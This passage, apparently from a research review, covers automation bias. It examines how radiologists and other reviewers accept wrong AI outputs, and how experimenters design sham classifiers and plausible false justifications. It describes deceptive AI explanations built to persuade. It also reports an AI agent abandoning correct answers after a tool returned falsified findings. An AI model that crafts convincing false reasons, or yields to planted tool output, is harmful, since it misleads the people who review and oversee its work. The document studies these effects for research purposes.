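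Confidence may be a poor way to identify people who defer against their own judgment, even though they should feel unsure of the answer. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, greater confidence during the assisted session was associated with greater reliance on the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests how this can happen. Radiology residents gave reasons for revising their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, a standard grade of suspicion, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so their confidence could change without their seeing anything new in the image. These reasons are self-reported, and people may not know, or want to admit,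 that they deferred.

### Where mammogram readers look

Eye tracking records where people look without making them click. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used it with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, assessed them again with commercial AI software. The software marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. It correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

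On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from ten cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, gives a p-value of 0.002. The median reader had found ten of these cancers without the software six weeks earlier, so inability to detect them cannot explain the drop.

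The changes in eye movements were much smaller. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the software and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). On the false positives, the healthy cases that the software had marked, their fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attribute them to the false positives.

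Hall quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that reduced search effort led to the undetected cancers. They also found no change in fixations when the software was correct. The drop in search is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because an overall fixation rate doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer. A reader who missed a cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked at it and either failed to recognise it or suspected something and deferred to the software.

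Even a complete record of where people looked could not show whether they failed to notice an error or deferred to the classifier. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to report it. Deference is unlikely to explain this failure. Asking people immediately afterwards what they had seen, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, would help to distinguish not noticing from deferring.

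In the mammography study, the software's false positives surprisingly made readers less likely to recall healthy women for further tests. On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, rose from 21% when they worked alone to 39% with the software (p = 0.004). On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the software, which had given its three marks scores of 35, 35 and 10. These low scores may have reassured the readers.

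Alternatively, the readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round. That would explain the higher specificity and lower sensitivity without any loss of attention. Because everyone used the software second, its effect cannot be separated from the effect of order. Having half the readers start with the software would have solved this. The researchers also acknowledge that they had few true negatives, used one company's product and tested readers with little experience of working with AI.

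Looking at less of an image sometimes improves a reading. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This narrower search could be harmful when the software fails to mark a cancer. The number of fixations also depends on the image. In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, six observers made fewer fixations on simulated images of less dense breasts, which they diagnosed more quickly. Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing readings of the same images.

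Eye tracking also loses data. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with three readers, kept a case only if the equipment had captured the reader's gaze for more than half the time in both sessions, and so had to discard some recordings.

### When checking less is reasonable

Even a perfect record of what people checked would not show how much they should have checked. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally require that a person monitors less than some proper standard and that failures result. Researchers have often measured complacency by counting missed or late detections, without comparing the person's monitoring to such a standard. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they argue that calling behaviour complacent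 blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

An operator with several tasks has to look away from each at times, and so will miss some failures however sensibly they divide their attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* accounts for the kind of objection Moray and Inagaki raise by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and how much is lost by departing from it.

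For a reviewer with one task, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, provides a simple standard. Checking costs time, and each further second is less likely to reveal an error, because the reviewer would probably have found it by then. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost should stop when another second of checking is expected to save less than a second later. If the chance of not yet having found an error falls exponentially, this gives two formulas:

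- Lowest error rate worth checking for = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an error that gets through − cost of correcting it)
- Best checking time = average time to find an error × ln(actual error rate ÷ lowest error rate worth checking for)

Suppose a reviewer takes five seconds on average to find an existing error and ten seconds to correct it, while a missed error wastes ten minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%, of outputs are wrong. The table applies this calculation to several error rates, including those for flagged and cleared posts in the platform example.

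| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best checking time | Errors caught | Outputs still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (flagged posts) | 21.5 seconds | 99% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 seconds | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 seconds | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.21% (cleared posts) | None | 0% | 0.21% |

The catch rate falls from 99% to zero, although this reviewer does the right amount of checking in every row. As the classifier improves, the work gets faster, but the share of outputs still wrong after review stays the same until the reviewer stops checking altogether.

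If an experimenter secretly raises the share of wrong all-clears from 0.21% to 10%, a reviewer who knows the usual rate and doesn't notice the change will keep accepting every all-clear. The experimenter will record a catch rate of zero and may call it complacency, but the reviewer's behavior was sensible given the usual error rate.

The standard depends heavily on the losses involved. If a missed fraud took up five hours instead of ten minutes, the same reviewer should spend about ten seconds on every cleared post. Buyers usually bear the loss from a missed fraud, so a reviewer who minimises only their own effort will check too little. Lijo shows that mistakes about the error rate also cause unequal losses. When errors are common enough to be worth checking for in either case, underestimating a system's error rate by a factor of ten causes nearly five times as much loss as overestimating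 it by the same factor.

Researchers can test whether people are saving effort sensibly by changing the stated error rate, the effort of checking or the consequences of a mistake. Lijo varied the stated error rate for an AI reviewer responsible for nine figures in each of a series of business briefs. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the truth. People may behave differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises human experiments on the other two factors, in which participants engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more prominent.

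Most participants in experiments have little to lose from a mistake. Lijo discusses a study of management consultants who worked faster with AI on a task it handled badly, and were more often wrong. They may have trusted the AI too much, or seen little reason to check carefully when no client would use the answer. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered did not improve accuracy, but it was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth of participants. For someone with an average chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence for ten tables.

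## How a wrong output is made

A planted error must be definitely wrong but still look like something the classifier might produce. If the reference answer is doubtful, a reviewer who accepts the error may be right. If the error looks strange, reviewers may reject it for that reason or guess what the experiment is about.

### The procedure

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, describe in unusual detail how they made their errors. They had 92 radiologists grade 15 mammograms with help from a sham AI system, which they told the radiologists was real. The grades came from the BI-RADS scale, on which 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer and 5 means that cancer is very likely. Their study illustrates most of the steps:

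1. Fix the reference answer. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues took it from clinical reports based on double reading, and a third experienced reader confirmed it. They left out grade 1 because doctors treat it as interchangeable with grade 2, so either answer could have been right.
2. Choose the cases. A panel of three experienced radiologists picked mammograms typical of clinical work. The researchers stopped at 15 so that participants could finish without a break.
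3. Decide which outputs to falsify, in which direction and by how much. Each breast had its own suggestion, which made 30, and eight of these (27%) were wrong. Four were too high and four too low. Six were off by one grade and only two by two grades, since large errors should be rarer in practice and too many of them might have destroyed the participants' trust.
4. Add whatever normally comes with the verdict, such as a score, a mark on the image or a written reason. A senior radiologist drew heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing where the system supposedly saw signs of cancer. The same person rated features such as the shape and margin of a mass from −3 to 3, and the ratings appeared as a bar chart.
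5. Ask experts who are not taking part whether a working system could have produced each output. They should see the false outputs mixed with correct ones and not know which are which. One of the eight wrong suggestions, an excessive grade for the left breast in the tenth case, had little visible effect on the participants' grades. A check of this kind might have shown beforehand that it was too obvious.
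6. Randomise which reviewer sees which error. The simplest way is to prepare every case with both a right and a wrong output and show each version to half of the reviewers. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed everyone the same errors in the same order, so poor grades on those eight breasts may partly reflect harder images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) used two versions of each of 15 invented cases in a study of 20 radiology residents.
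7. Ask reviewers afterwards whether they suspected anything. An open question about the purpose of the study should come first, because a question about fake outputs gives the answer away. Researchers should decide in advance what to do with the data of those who did suspect.
8. Debrief the reviewers by explaining what was false. Otherwise they may take a mistaken impression of real software back to work. If the study has several sessions, this has to wait until the last one.

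The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. But they saw a suggestion only if they clicked a button, which they did in 84% of the tasks. The 28% may therefore include cases where the radiologist never saw the wrong suggestion, as well as cases where they saw it and rejected it.

Counting only the cases where the false output was seen can make a large difference to the measured rate of deference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested AI agents instead of people. The agents answered questions about medical images and could then call an analysis tool, which returned a false finding. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave up three of its 15 correct answers, or 20%. But it had called the tool in only eight of those 15 cases, so it gave up 37.5% of the answers that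 the tool contradicted.

### Twelve false results on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions. At each reading, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and how confident they were. The reference answers were unusually reliable because half of the patients had lung cancer confirmed by biopsy, and the other half had a clear CT scan within two weeks of the X-ray.

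In the first session, the radiologists read the images without AI results. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The researchers told the radiologists that each of these sessions tested a different AI program, but there were no programs. Atalay, a chest radiologist, had chosen the result for every image. He made 78 results correct, 8 false positives and 4 false negatives, and all three sessions used the same results.

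The cover story had to explain anything that might look odd. Few clinics see this many tumours, so the researchers said that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. They also promised to compare the radiologists' performance, to make them try hard, but never did so.

They told the radiologists that each program had an area under the ROC curve above 0.85, and that part was true. This common measure of accuracy is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For a classifier with only two possible outputs, it equals the average of the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives cleared. Here that is the average of 41/45 and 37/45, or 0.87.

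The radiologists saw sham AI results in three sessions. In two "keep" sessions, the experimenter told them the results would stay on file, and in the "delete" session, the experimenter said the results would not be saved. In one keep session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal". The table gives the radiologists' error rates on the 12 falsified cases.

| | No AI | Keep, no box | Delete, no box | Keep, box |
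|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked "Normal" (4 cases): no scan ordered | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients marked "Abnormal" (8 cases): scan ordered | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

These estimates come from a statistical model of five radiologists. The researchers excluded the sixth, who had guessed the study might be about the radiologists' own behaviour and had not noticed the instructions about keeping or deleting results.

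The radiologists had wanted a scan for half of these healthy patients before any AI was involved, as the first column shows. Without that baseline, they would seem far more easily misled by false positives than by false negatives. In the session with results kept and no box, false positives raised their error rate by 35 percentage points and false negatives raised it by 30. The increase was statistically significant in every session with AI except for false positives with a box (p = 0.052), which the paper's abstract lists as significant.

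The AI sessions differed by only a few readings. Five radiologists each read four false negatives per session, for a total of 20 readings, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% with a box (p = 0.04) is a difference of two or three readings. Keeping and deleting the result differed significantly only for false positives (p = 0.03), by about two readings in 40. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to contradict a result that stays on record.

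The box's help with false negatives is also odd, since it never appeared on one. The researchers attribute it to boxes on other images saving the radiologists effort, which they could then put into searching the images without a box. But the box session always came last, so the radiologists may just have improved with practice.

### Reading the same images again

Each of the five radiologists read every X-ray both with and without AI, so differences in skill between groups could not affect the results. This matters a great deal with so few participants. The risk of this design is that radiologists remember cases from one session to the next. The sessions were 114 days apart on average, so the radiologists probably did not remember many of the 90 X-rays or notice that three supposedly different programs made the same 12 mistakes.

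The order of the sessions is a more serious problem, because the session without AI always came first. But a gradual shift in readiness to order scans, like the one that may have affected the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, is unlikely to explain the main result, because both kinds of error became more common on the falsified cases while accuracy improved on the cases where the AI's result was right. There is no similar evidence to rule out such a shift in the comparison between box and no box.

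Readers also change their answers for no particular reason, as the pathology experts may sometimes have done. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed each display twice. When the letters were clearly visible, missing the T the first time did not predict missing it the second time. If a radiologist misses a particular cancer in a random 20% of readings, there is a 16% chance (80% × 20%) that they will find it in one session and miss it in the next. Bernstein and colleagues avoided blaming the AI for such changes by comparing overall error rates, where random changes in the two directions cancel out on average.

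### Wrong grades on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first ten cases built up the system's credibility, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The interface probably helped too. It loaded each mammogram, evaluated it and displayed a heatmap that readers could switch off, according to the captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

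AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong, a larger difference than in any comparison in the chest X-ray study. But the two columns compare different mammograms, rather than the same ones with and without AI. If the 12 falsified cases were harder to grade, accuracy on them would have been lower anyway. Harder cases would not as easily explain the large gap between the least and most experienced readers when suggestions were wrong, since their accuracy was almost the same when suggestions were right.

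A doctor can get the grade right and the plan for the patient wrong, or the reverse. In the study of 20 residents, the researchers scored the BI-RADS grade and the plan separately. When the AI's estimate was wrong and the residents still chose the right grade, they followed the AI to a wrong plan 19.4% of the time. An experimenter who scored only the grades would have counted these cases as successful resistance to the AI's error.

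AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) altered the output of a real model instead of inventing one. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart. They worked without AI in the first round, with the AI's grades in the second, and with grades and heatmaps in the third. On 30% of the mammograms, the researchers had moved the AI's grade by one category, a change they considered plausible and not obviously wrong.

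In half of the readings with an altered grade, the radiologists saw the grade before making their own decision, and they followed it 36.1% of the time (65 of 180). In the other half, they decided first, then switched from a correct answer to the altered grade 33.9% of the time (61 of 180). The difference of four readings gives little support to an initial reading without AI, which AuntMinnieEurope lists among the possible safeguards. The second figure also excludes mistakes the radiologists made before they saw the AI's grade, while the first may include mistakes they would have made alone.

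With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The heatmap round came last, as the box session did in the chest X-ray study, so practice may again have contributed. The heatmaps may also have revealed which grades had been altered. They came from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. If the researchers changed only the grade, the heatmap still showed what had led the model to its original answer. A bright red patch beside a reassuring grade would then have given radiologists a clue that a natural error might not, because a model's mistake and its heatmap come from the same calculation. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided this by having a person draw the heatmaps, though a radiologist may also misjudge which parts of an image would influence a model.

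Another difficulty with altering real output is that the model already makes mistakes. Suppose it graded 90% of the 200 mammograms correctly. About 14 of the 140 unaltered grades would then be wrong. About six of the 60 altered grades would also have been wrong to begin with, and changing them might accidentally correct some. The true error rate would therefore be 34% to 37%. Researchers can prevent accidental corrections by altering only outputs that match the reference answer.

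Researchers also need to choose carefully which grade to change and by how much. Moving a grade from 1 to 2 changes nothing for the patient, while moving it from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan. If the study shows people only a flag or an all-clear, changing the score matters only if it crosses the threshold between them.

Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that a 30% error rate is far higher than a system in clinical use would have, and they present their results as evidence that wrong advice can mislead readers, not as an estimate of how often it does. The least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the altered grades they saw first and the most experienced followed 30.0%, but this comparison is even weaker evidence because each group had only two people.

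### Simulating the classifier

An experimenter can set the classifier's accuracy and let chance determine which cases it gets wrong. For each case, a computer draws a number that represents the strength of the classifier's evidence that the case is positive. The number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is 0 for negative cases and higher for positive ones. The distance between the two means is d′, the classifier's sensitivity. The simulated classifier flags every case whose number is above a threshold.

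If d′ is 2.2 and the threshold is midway between the means, at 1.1, then:

- Share of positives flagged = Φ(2.2 − 1.1) = Φ(1.1) = 86.4%
- Share of negatives flagged = 1 − Φ(1.1) = 13.6%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table shows the average results for 1,000 cases at 2% prevalence, with this threshold and a stricter one.

| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision |
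|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (midway) | 17.3 | 2.7 | 133.0 | 847.0 | 12% |
| 1.6 (stricter) | 14.5 | 5.5 | 53.7 | 926.3 | 21% |

With d′ unchanged, the stricter threshold removes 79 false positives and adds about three false negatives. The actual numbers vary between simulations. With the midway threshold, about 5% of simulations would contain no false negatives, so a researcher who needs exactly three should keep drawing sets until one contains exactly three.

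This method also produces believable scores. For a case with evidence x, the odds that it is positive are:

odds = prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) × e^(2.2 × (x − 1.1))

At 2% prevalence, a case with evidence of 1.2, just above the midway threshold, has a 2.5% chance of being positive, compared with 57% for a case with evidence of 3. Most false positives fall just above the threshold, but a few get high scores by chance.

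The experimenter can then show reviewers the same evidence in different forms. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Xin Zhou, 2026) compared a yes-or-no alarm, an alarm that expressed likelihood, and an automated decision in a simulated subway security task, each at three levels of reliability.

The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe used a simulated classifier in an experiment registered as Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*. The protocol sets d′ at 2.2 and the criterion at c = 0.5, which gives the stricter threshold of 1.6. Twelve observers looked at arrays of coloured shapes and judged whether each array was "bad" from its predominant colour. The number of shapes of each colour also came from one of two normal distributions, depending on whether the array was bad.

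The simulated AI acted as a second reader. The observer answered first, and if the AI's verdict differed, the observer was told and could change the answer. In earlier experiments in the series, observers were more accurate with the second reader than alone when half of the arrays were bad, but less accurate when only 10% were. The new experiment therefore tested prevalences of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%, with and without the AI. The hypothesis was that the second reader would help less at low prevalence because more of its warnings would be wrong.

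The 12 observers each had 200 test trials for every combination, or 19,200 judgments in total. Bernstein and colleagues obtained 1,800 from their five radiologists over four sessions. Wolfe could collect so many because anyone with normal colour vision and reasonable eyesight can judge coloured shapes, and a computer can generate as many arrays as needed. For similar reasons, Johnson (2025) developed Blockies, a system that generates images for simulated diagnostic tasks. Experimenters can control the traits and biases in the images and run large studies online without recruiting medical experts. However, people who judge coloured shapes lack a radiologist's training and responsibilities, and may respond differently to advice.

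### Errors by choice and errors by chance

The sham AI in the chest X-ray study was about as accurate as Wolfe's simulated one. It flagged 41 of 45 cancers and 8 of 45 healthy patients, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. But Atalay decided which 12 X-rays the AI would get wrong, and a different radiologist might have chosen others.

Bernstein and colleagues say that they falsified the AI's results for cases the radiologists were likely to get right, and that this probably made the AI's influence look smaller than it is. Their description fits the four cancers, which the radiologists hardly ever missed when working alone, but not the eight healthy patients, for whom the radiologists ordered a scan about half the time.

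This choice affects what the study appears to show. False positives raised the error rate by 35 percentage points out of a possible 49, since it started at 51%. False negatives raised it by 30 points out of a possible 97. The two effects are similar in percentage points, but as a share of the possible increase, the effect of false positives was more than twice as large (71% against 31%). If Atalay had picked clearer X-rays of healthy patients, both comparisons might have come out differently.

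Experimenters can use a mechanical rule to keep their own preferences from shaping the errors. Roy and colleagues had a computer draw 20 yes-or-no questions at random from a set of 251 about medical images, then made the tool's finding contradict the correct answer to each. No one inspected the questions or replaced any. The researchers acknowledge that this gave them exact control over the errors but made the errors less realistic.

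Simulated classifiers have the same weakness if their evidence is generated independently of what people see, because their errors then fall at random on easy and hard cases. Suppose reviewers working alone miss 20% of positive cases and the simulated classifier misses 13.6%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of positive cases will be missed by both. But real classifiers and human reviewers often make errors on the same cases, such as a faint tumour or an ambiguous post. If reviewers would miss half of the cases that the classifier misses, the share missed by both rises to 6.8%. A study with random errors would therefore make human review look more effective than it is.

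An experimenter can make the classifier's errors overlap with people's by basing its evidence partly on whatever makes a case hard for people. In a task like Wolfe's, the evidence could be the difference between the numbers of each colour, plus random variation. The classifier would then fail most often on arrays where the numbers are nearly equal, which people are also most likely to get wrong.

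## Justifications attached to wrong outputs

The sham AI in the chest X-ray study showed only the word "Normal" or "Abnormal". Many newer classifiers, especially those built on language models, also give a justification, such as a written reason, a highlighted passage or a mark on an image. People can notice a mistake because its justification is poor, or accept it because the justification is plausible, so a catch rate measured with bare wrong labels may be too high or too low for these classifiers.

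Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, measured how much a reason adds to the effect of a wrong verdict. They showed each of 1,192 people in the United States 20 news headlines or trivia statements, along with an AI system's verdicts, about half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Everyone rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise the rating after seeing the verdict. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

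Reasons can sway people even on subjects they know well. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for answers to common-sense questions. On average, people rated an answer higher when given a language model's argument for it and lower when given one against it.

### Four kinds of false reason

Suppose a platform bans selling tickets above face value and counts compulsory fees as part of the price. A harmless post reads: "Two tickets for Saturday at face value, £60 each. Postage is £5, or collect them free." A harmful version replaces the second sentence with "There is also a £50 handling fee." The table lists four kinds of reason that could accompany a wrong verdict on each post.

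| Kind of reason | False positive: flags the harmless post | False negative: clears the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant | The concert has sold out. | The seller's account is six years old. |
| Selective reading | The seller charges £5 on top of face value. | The seller asks £60 a ticket, which is face value. |
| Misapplied rule | Postage counts towards the price even when it is optional. | The limit covers the ticket price but not fees. |
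| Invented fact | The tickets have a face value of £45. | The seller refunds the handling fee at the venue. |

Each kind of justification requires a different check. Reviewers can catch a selective reading by rereading the post, but they need to know the rule to catch a misapplied one, and they may have to look up the concert to catch an invented face value. An experimenter who plants only one kind learns only how well reviewers make that check. In the study by Beck and colleagues, for instance, annotators caught most spelling errors but fewer than a third of the figures that broke the rules.

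Irrelevant reasons may be among the easier ones to reject. Danry and colleagues distinguished reasons that would prove the verdict if true from reasons that would not. When a false headline was wrongly judged true, people's belief in it was 0.35 points lower if the verdict did not follow from the reason (p = 0.02). The difference for true headlines was not significant (p = 0.13).

The reasons that real models give for wrong outputs are rarely wrong entirely. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) analysed the step-by-step reasons that language models gave for their verdicts on possible misinformation. Reasons for wrong verdicts contained some steps that supported the right answer, and reasons for right verdicts contained some that were useless or harmful. If an experimenter attaches absurd reasons to wrong outputs and flawless reasons to right ones, reviewers will spot the errors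 more easily than they would at work.

### Reasons for finding nothing wrong

An all-clear is harder to justify than a flag, and often harder to check, because the classifier has to rule out every violation instead of pointing to one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the difference with a maze. A program can prove that a route to the exit exists by highlighting one, which a person can quickly trace. If the highlighted route runs through a wall, another route may still work, so no single path can prove that no route to the exit exists.

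Every statement in the reason for a false negative can therefore be true. In the example, the seller does ask £60 a ticket, but reviewers who confirm this still have to notice the handling fee, which is missing from the reason.

The form of the reason also affects how hard the error is to catch. "No violation found" gives reviewers nothing specific to check. "The seller charges no compulsory fees" is contradicted by the next sentence of the post. "The handling fee is refundable" draws attention to the suspicious detail but presents it as acceptable. Experimenters should use whichever form the real classifier uses when it clears a post.

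If flags come with reasons and all-clears do not, the reasons may account for any difference in how often people accept false positives and false negatives. There is little earlier work to draw on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines harmful content detection, notes that few empirical studies compare explanation methods on false positives and false negatives.

### Who wrote the reason

The easiest way to plant an error with a reason is to keep the classifier's own wording when it is right and write new wording when it is wrong. Reviewers may then spot errors by their writing style, since the experimenter might write shorter sentences, use different vocabulary or sound less certain. Even reviewers who don't suspect a trick can learn that reasons in a certain style tend to be wrong. Their high catch rate in the experiment would not carry over to their actual work, where the same system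 writes all the reasons.

The opposite bias is also possible, since a careful experimenter may argue for a wrong verdict more persuasively than the classifier would. Either bias can arise when researchers edit a language model's advice to make it wrong, as they did with ChatGPT's advice in one diagnosis trial.

The remedy has several parts:

1. Use one generator for all the reasons. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline.
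2. Match the reasons for length, tone and expressed confidence. Danry and colleagues found no significant differences between their right and wrong reasons in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.
3. Include the reasons in the blind check of whether each output is plausible.
4. Show other people the reasons without the cases and ask them to guess which verdicts are wrong. If they do better than chance, something in the wording may be giving the errors away.

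Reasons for right and wrong answers can differ in quality even when the same language model writes both, because the model may hedge more or argue less coherently when told to defend a wrong answer. Danry and colleagues wanted to test wrong reasons at their most convincing, so they generated five right and five wrong reasons for each of 40 headlines, then filtered them until 28 headlines had one good reason of each kind. A platform that wants to forecast its own catch rate instead needs reasons that match the quality of its classifier's real ones, even if that makes the wrong ones less plausible.

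None of this helps if the reference answer is wrong. In one published example, Danry and colleagues counted the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The reason they gave for calling it false, which was meant to be deceptive, was that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who believed that reason was right. This was a trivia item, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

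### Crossing verdicts with reasons

Researchers can measure the effect of a reason only if some reviewers see the same verdict without it. A two-by-two design combines correct and wrong verdicts with the presence and absence of a reason. Researchers randomise which combination each reviewer sees, and two differences then matter:

- Effect on correct verdicts = share accepted with a reason − share accepted without one
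- Effect on wrong verdicts = share accepted with a reason − share accepted without one

If adding a reason raises acceptance of correct and wrong verdicts by similar amounts, it has mainly made people more willing to agree. If it raises acceptance of correct verdicts and lowers acceptance of wrong ones, it has helped people tell them apart. To study both kinds of error, researchers need to run this comparison once for flags and once for all-clears.

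In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a very similar experiment in the medical journal *JAMA*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

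| Clinicians' accuracy | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model did serious harm, and the explanations did not clearly reduce it. Their estimated benefit was about two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the difficulty to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

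A 2024 study in *Radiology* compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was wrong on two of them, chosen at random. One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Three radiologists had prepared all the explanations, for both right and wrong advice, which reduced the risk that differences between authors would reveal the errors.

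When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, which was not a significant difference. Physicians with boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. All the advice came with an explanation, so the study could not show whether either kind was better than none. It also provided little evidence on flags and all-clears, because in six of the eight cases the wrong advice named one disorder in place of another.

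### Reasons written by language models

Three experiments from 2026 compared verdicts with and without a language model's reasons. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 produced all the verdicts and reasons from the same instructions, so its errors were natural and written in its usual style. The researchers selected cars so that 75% of the verdicts were right.

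In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task that participants could hardly check. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

By contrast, the 208 participants in *Show me the evidence* by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) could easily check the AI system's verdicts. They saw its verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and could open two evidence documents with a click. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

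| Share of verdicts accepted | Correct, no reason | Correct, with reason | Wrong, no reason | Wrong, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60.4% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Warren and colleagues | 72.8% | 76.1% | 35.5% | 39.5% |

Acceptance rose in every comparison, but only by two to four points for wrong verdicts. Each of these increases could easily be due to chance, and so could their average of about three points across the experiments. In the car study, reasons increased overall accuracy by 2.9 points, largely because people agreed more often with verdicts that were mostly right. If half the verdicts had been wrong and people had responded the same way, the gain would have been only 1.2 points.

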